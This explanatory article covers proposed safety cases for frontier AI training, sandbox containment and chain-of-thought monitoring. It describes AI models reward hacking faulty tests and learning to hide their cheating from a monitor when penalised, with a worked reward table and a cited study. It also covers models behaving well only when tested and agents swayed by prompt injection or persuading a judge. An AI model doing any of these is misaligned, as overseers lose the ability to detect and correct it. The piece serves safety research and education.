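Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

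OpenAI's guidelines combine three kinds of protection, which The Indian Express describes in detail in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Alignment training, which makes the model more likely to act as its developers intend, begins with the rewards. If a coding task has a faulty test, a model can earn the full reward by exploiting the fault, and the learning algorithm will reinforce this behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI recommends searching training tasks for such faults and adjusting the graders to penalise models that exploit them.

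Containment limits what a model can reach if this training fails. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from training to attack the model's sandbox, so that engineers can close any gaps this reveals. Like adversarial training, this is a search for failures, but in the environment instead of the policy. Monitoring covers what the sandbox doesn't block. The guidelines call for live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and for transcripts that nobody can alter.

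According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave, than after deployment. It now favours training its most advanced models without live internet access. A deployed agent needs wider access to be useful, so its alignment training and the controls built into the product matter more. The September guidelines cover only the training stage.

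These protections affect each other. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, because a model that behaves well only during tests would produce misleading evidence of its alignment. Training can also make monitoring less effective.

### When the monitor's verdict becomes a reward

OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it is going to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. An obvious way to reduce cheating is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. The model then learns to maximise

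E[R − λM],

where R is the task reward, M is 1 if the monitor raises a flag and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The model can lower the penalty by cheating less or by cheating in a way that the monitor doesn't recognise.

The table gives an example with invented numbers and a penalty of 1.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Flagged | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.60 | 1% | 0.59 |
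| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1.00 | 90% | 0.10 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1.00 | 10% | 0.90 |

Without the penalty, open and hidden cheating tie for the highest reward. The penalty removes the advantage of open cheating, but hidden cheating still earns more than honest work. A penalty of 5 would make honest work the best choice, with a reward of 0.55 compared with 0.50 for hidden cheating. But if the model gets better at hiding, so that the monitor flags hidden cheating only 1% of the time, hidden cheating and honest work incur the same average penalty, and no value of λ will make honest work the better choice.

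Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, and used another language model to monitor its chain of thought. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and applied strong pressure, the model kept cheating but left its intention out of its reasoning, so the monitor raised fewer alarms.

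The intervention penalties described earlier can also leave a policy with the unsafe actions that its monitor misses. In that setting, though, the cart can change its distance from the wall only by moving. A language model's policy writes its own chain of thought, so training can change the text the monitor reads without changing the policy's behaviour.

For this reason, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend against giving automated graders access to the chain of thought. A grader can still penalise cheating that appears in the agent's actions or results, while the monitor reads the reasoning but has no effect on the reward. This may not remove the pressure entirely, since the same network produces the reasoning and the actions, and training on one can affect the other.

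The separation can also fail by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had affected the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning behind its recent models. Its analysis found evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed. An occasional lapse may therefore do little harm, but deliberately and persistently training a model to satisfy its monitor is a different case.

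Engineers can still use the monitor's verdict to guide training when it is kept out of the reward. If the monitor finds that a model is exploiting a faulty test, they can repair the test, which removes the reason to cheat, or stop the run. Even these decisions favour models that the monitor doesn't flag, so a developer who keeps changing the setup until the flags stop may end up with a model that hides its behaviour. But a few such decisions exert far less pressure than a penalty applied to every training example.

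Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly argues in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that a developer should be able to claim that training did not reward subversion of its controls and that the monitor would detect subversive reasoning. Penalizing the chain of thought weakens both claims, because it can reward concealment and makes a transcript without subversive reasoning less informative.

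### Why an outside attacker is different

Training Atlas against injected instructions doesn't create the same conflict. The adversary writes the web page or email, and the agent does better by ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the user's task. If the test is whether the resignation letter was sent, the agent can't pass by rewording its reasoning. OpenAI's attacker reads that reasoning to improve the attack, which is different from rewarding the agent for how its reasoning looks.

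When the monitor's output is part of the reward, the policy acts as the adversary. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm searches for behaviour that the fixed monitor wrongly accepts, much as the adversaries in Go searched for KataGo's weaknesses. Engineers could retrain the monitor, but they would need examples of the misbehaviour it had missed, which are the hardest to find.

If a language model judges whether a browser agent resisted a prompt injection, and the agent's reward depends on that judgment, the agent could learn to convince the judge instead of resisting the attack. Developers can avoid this by checking the outcome directly when actions leave a clear record, such as a sent email or a bank transfer. Direct checks are harder when the harm is an omission, for example when a planted instruction makes the agent leave a warning out of a summary.
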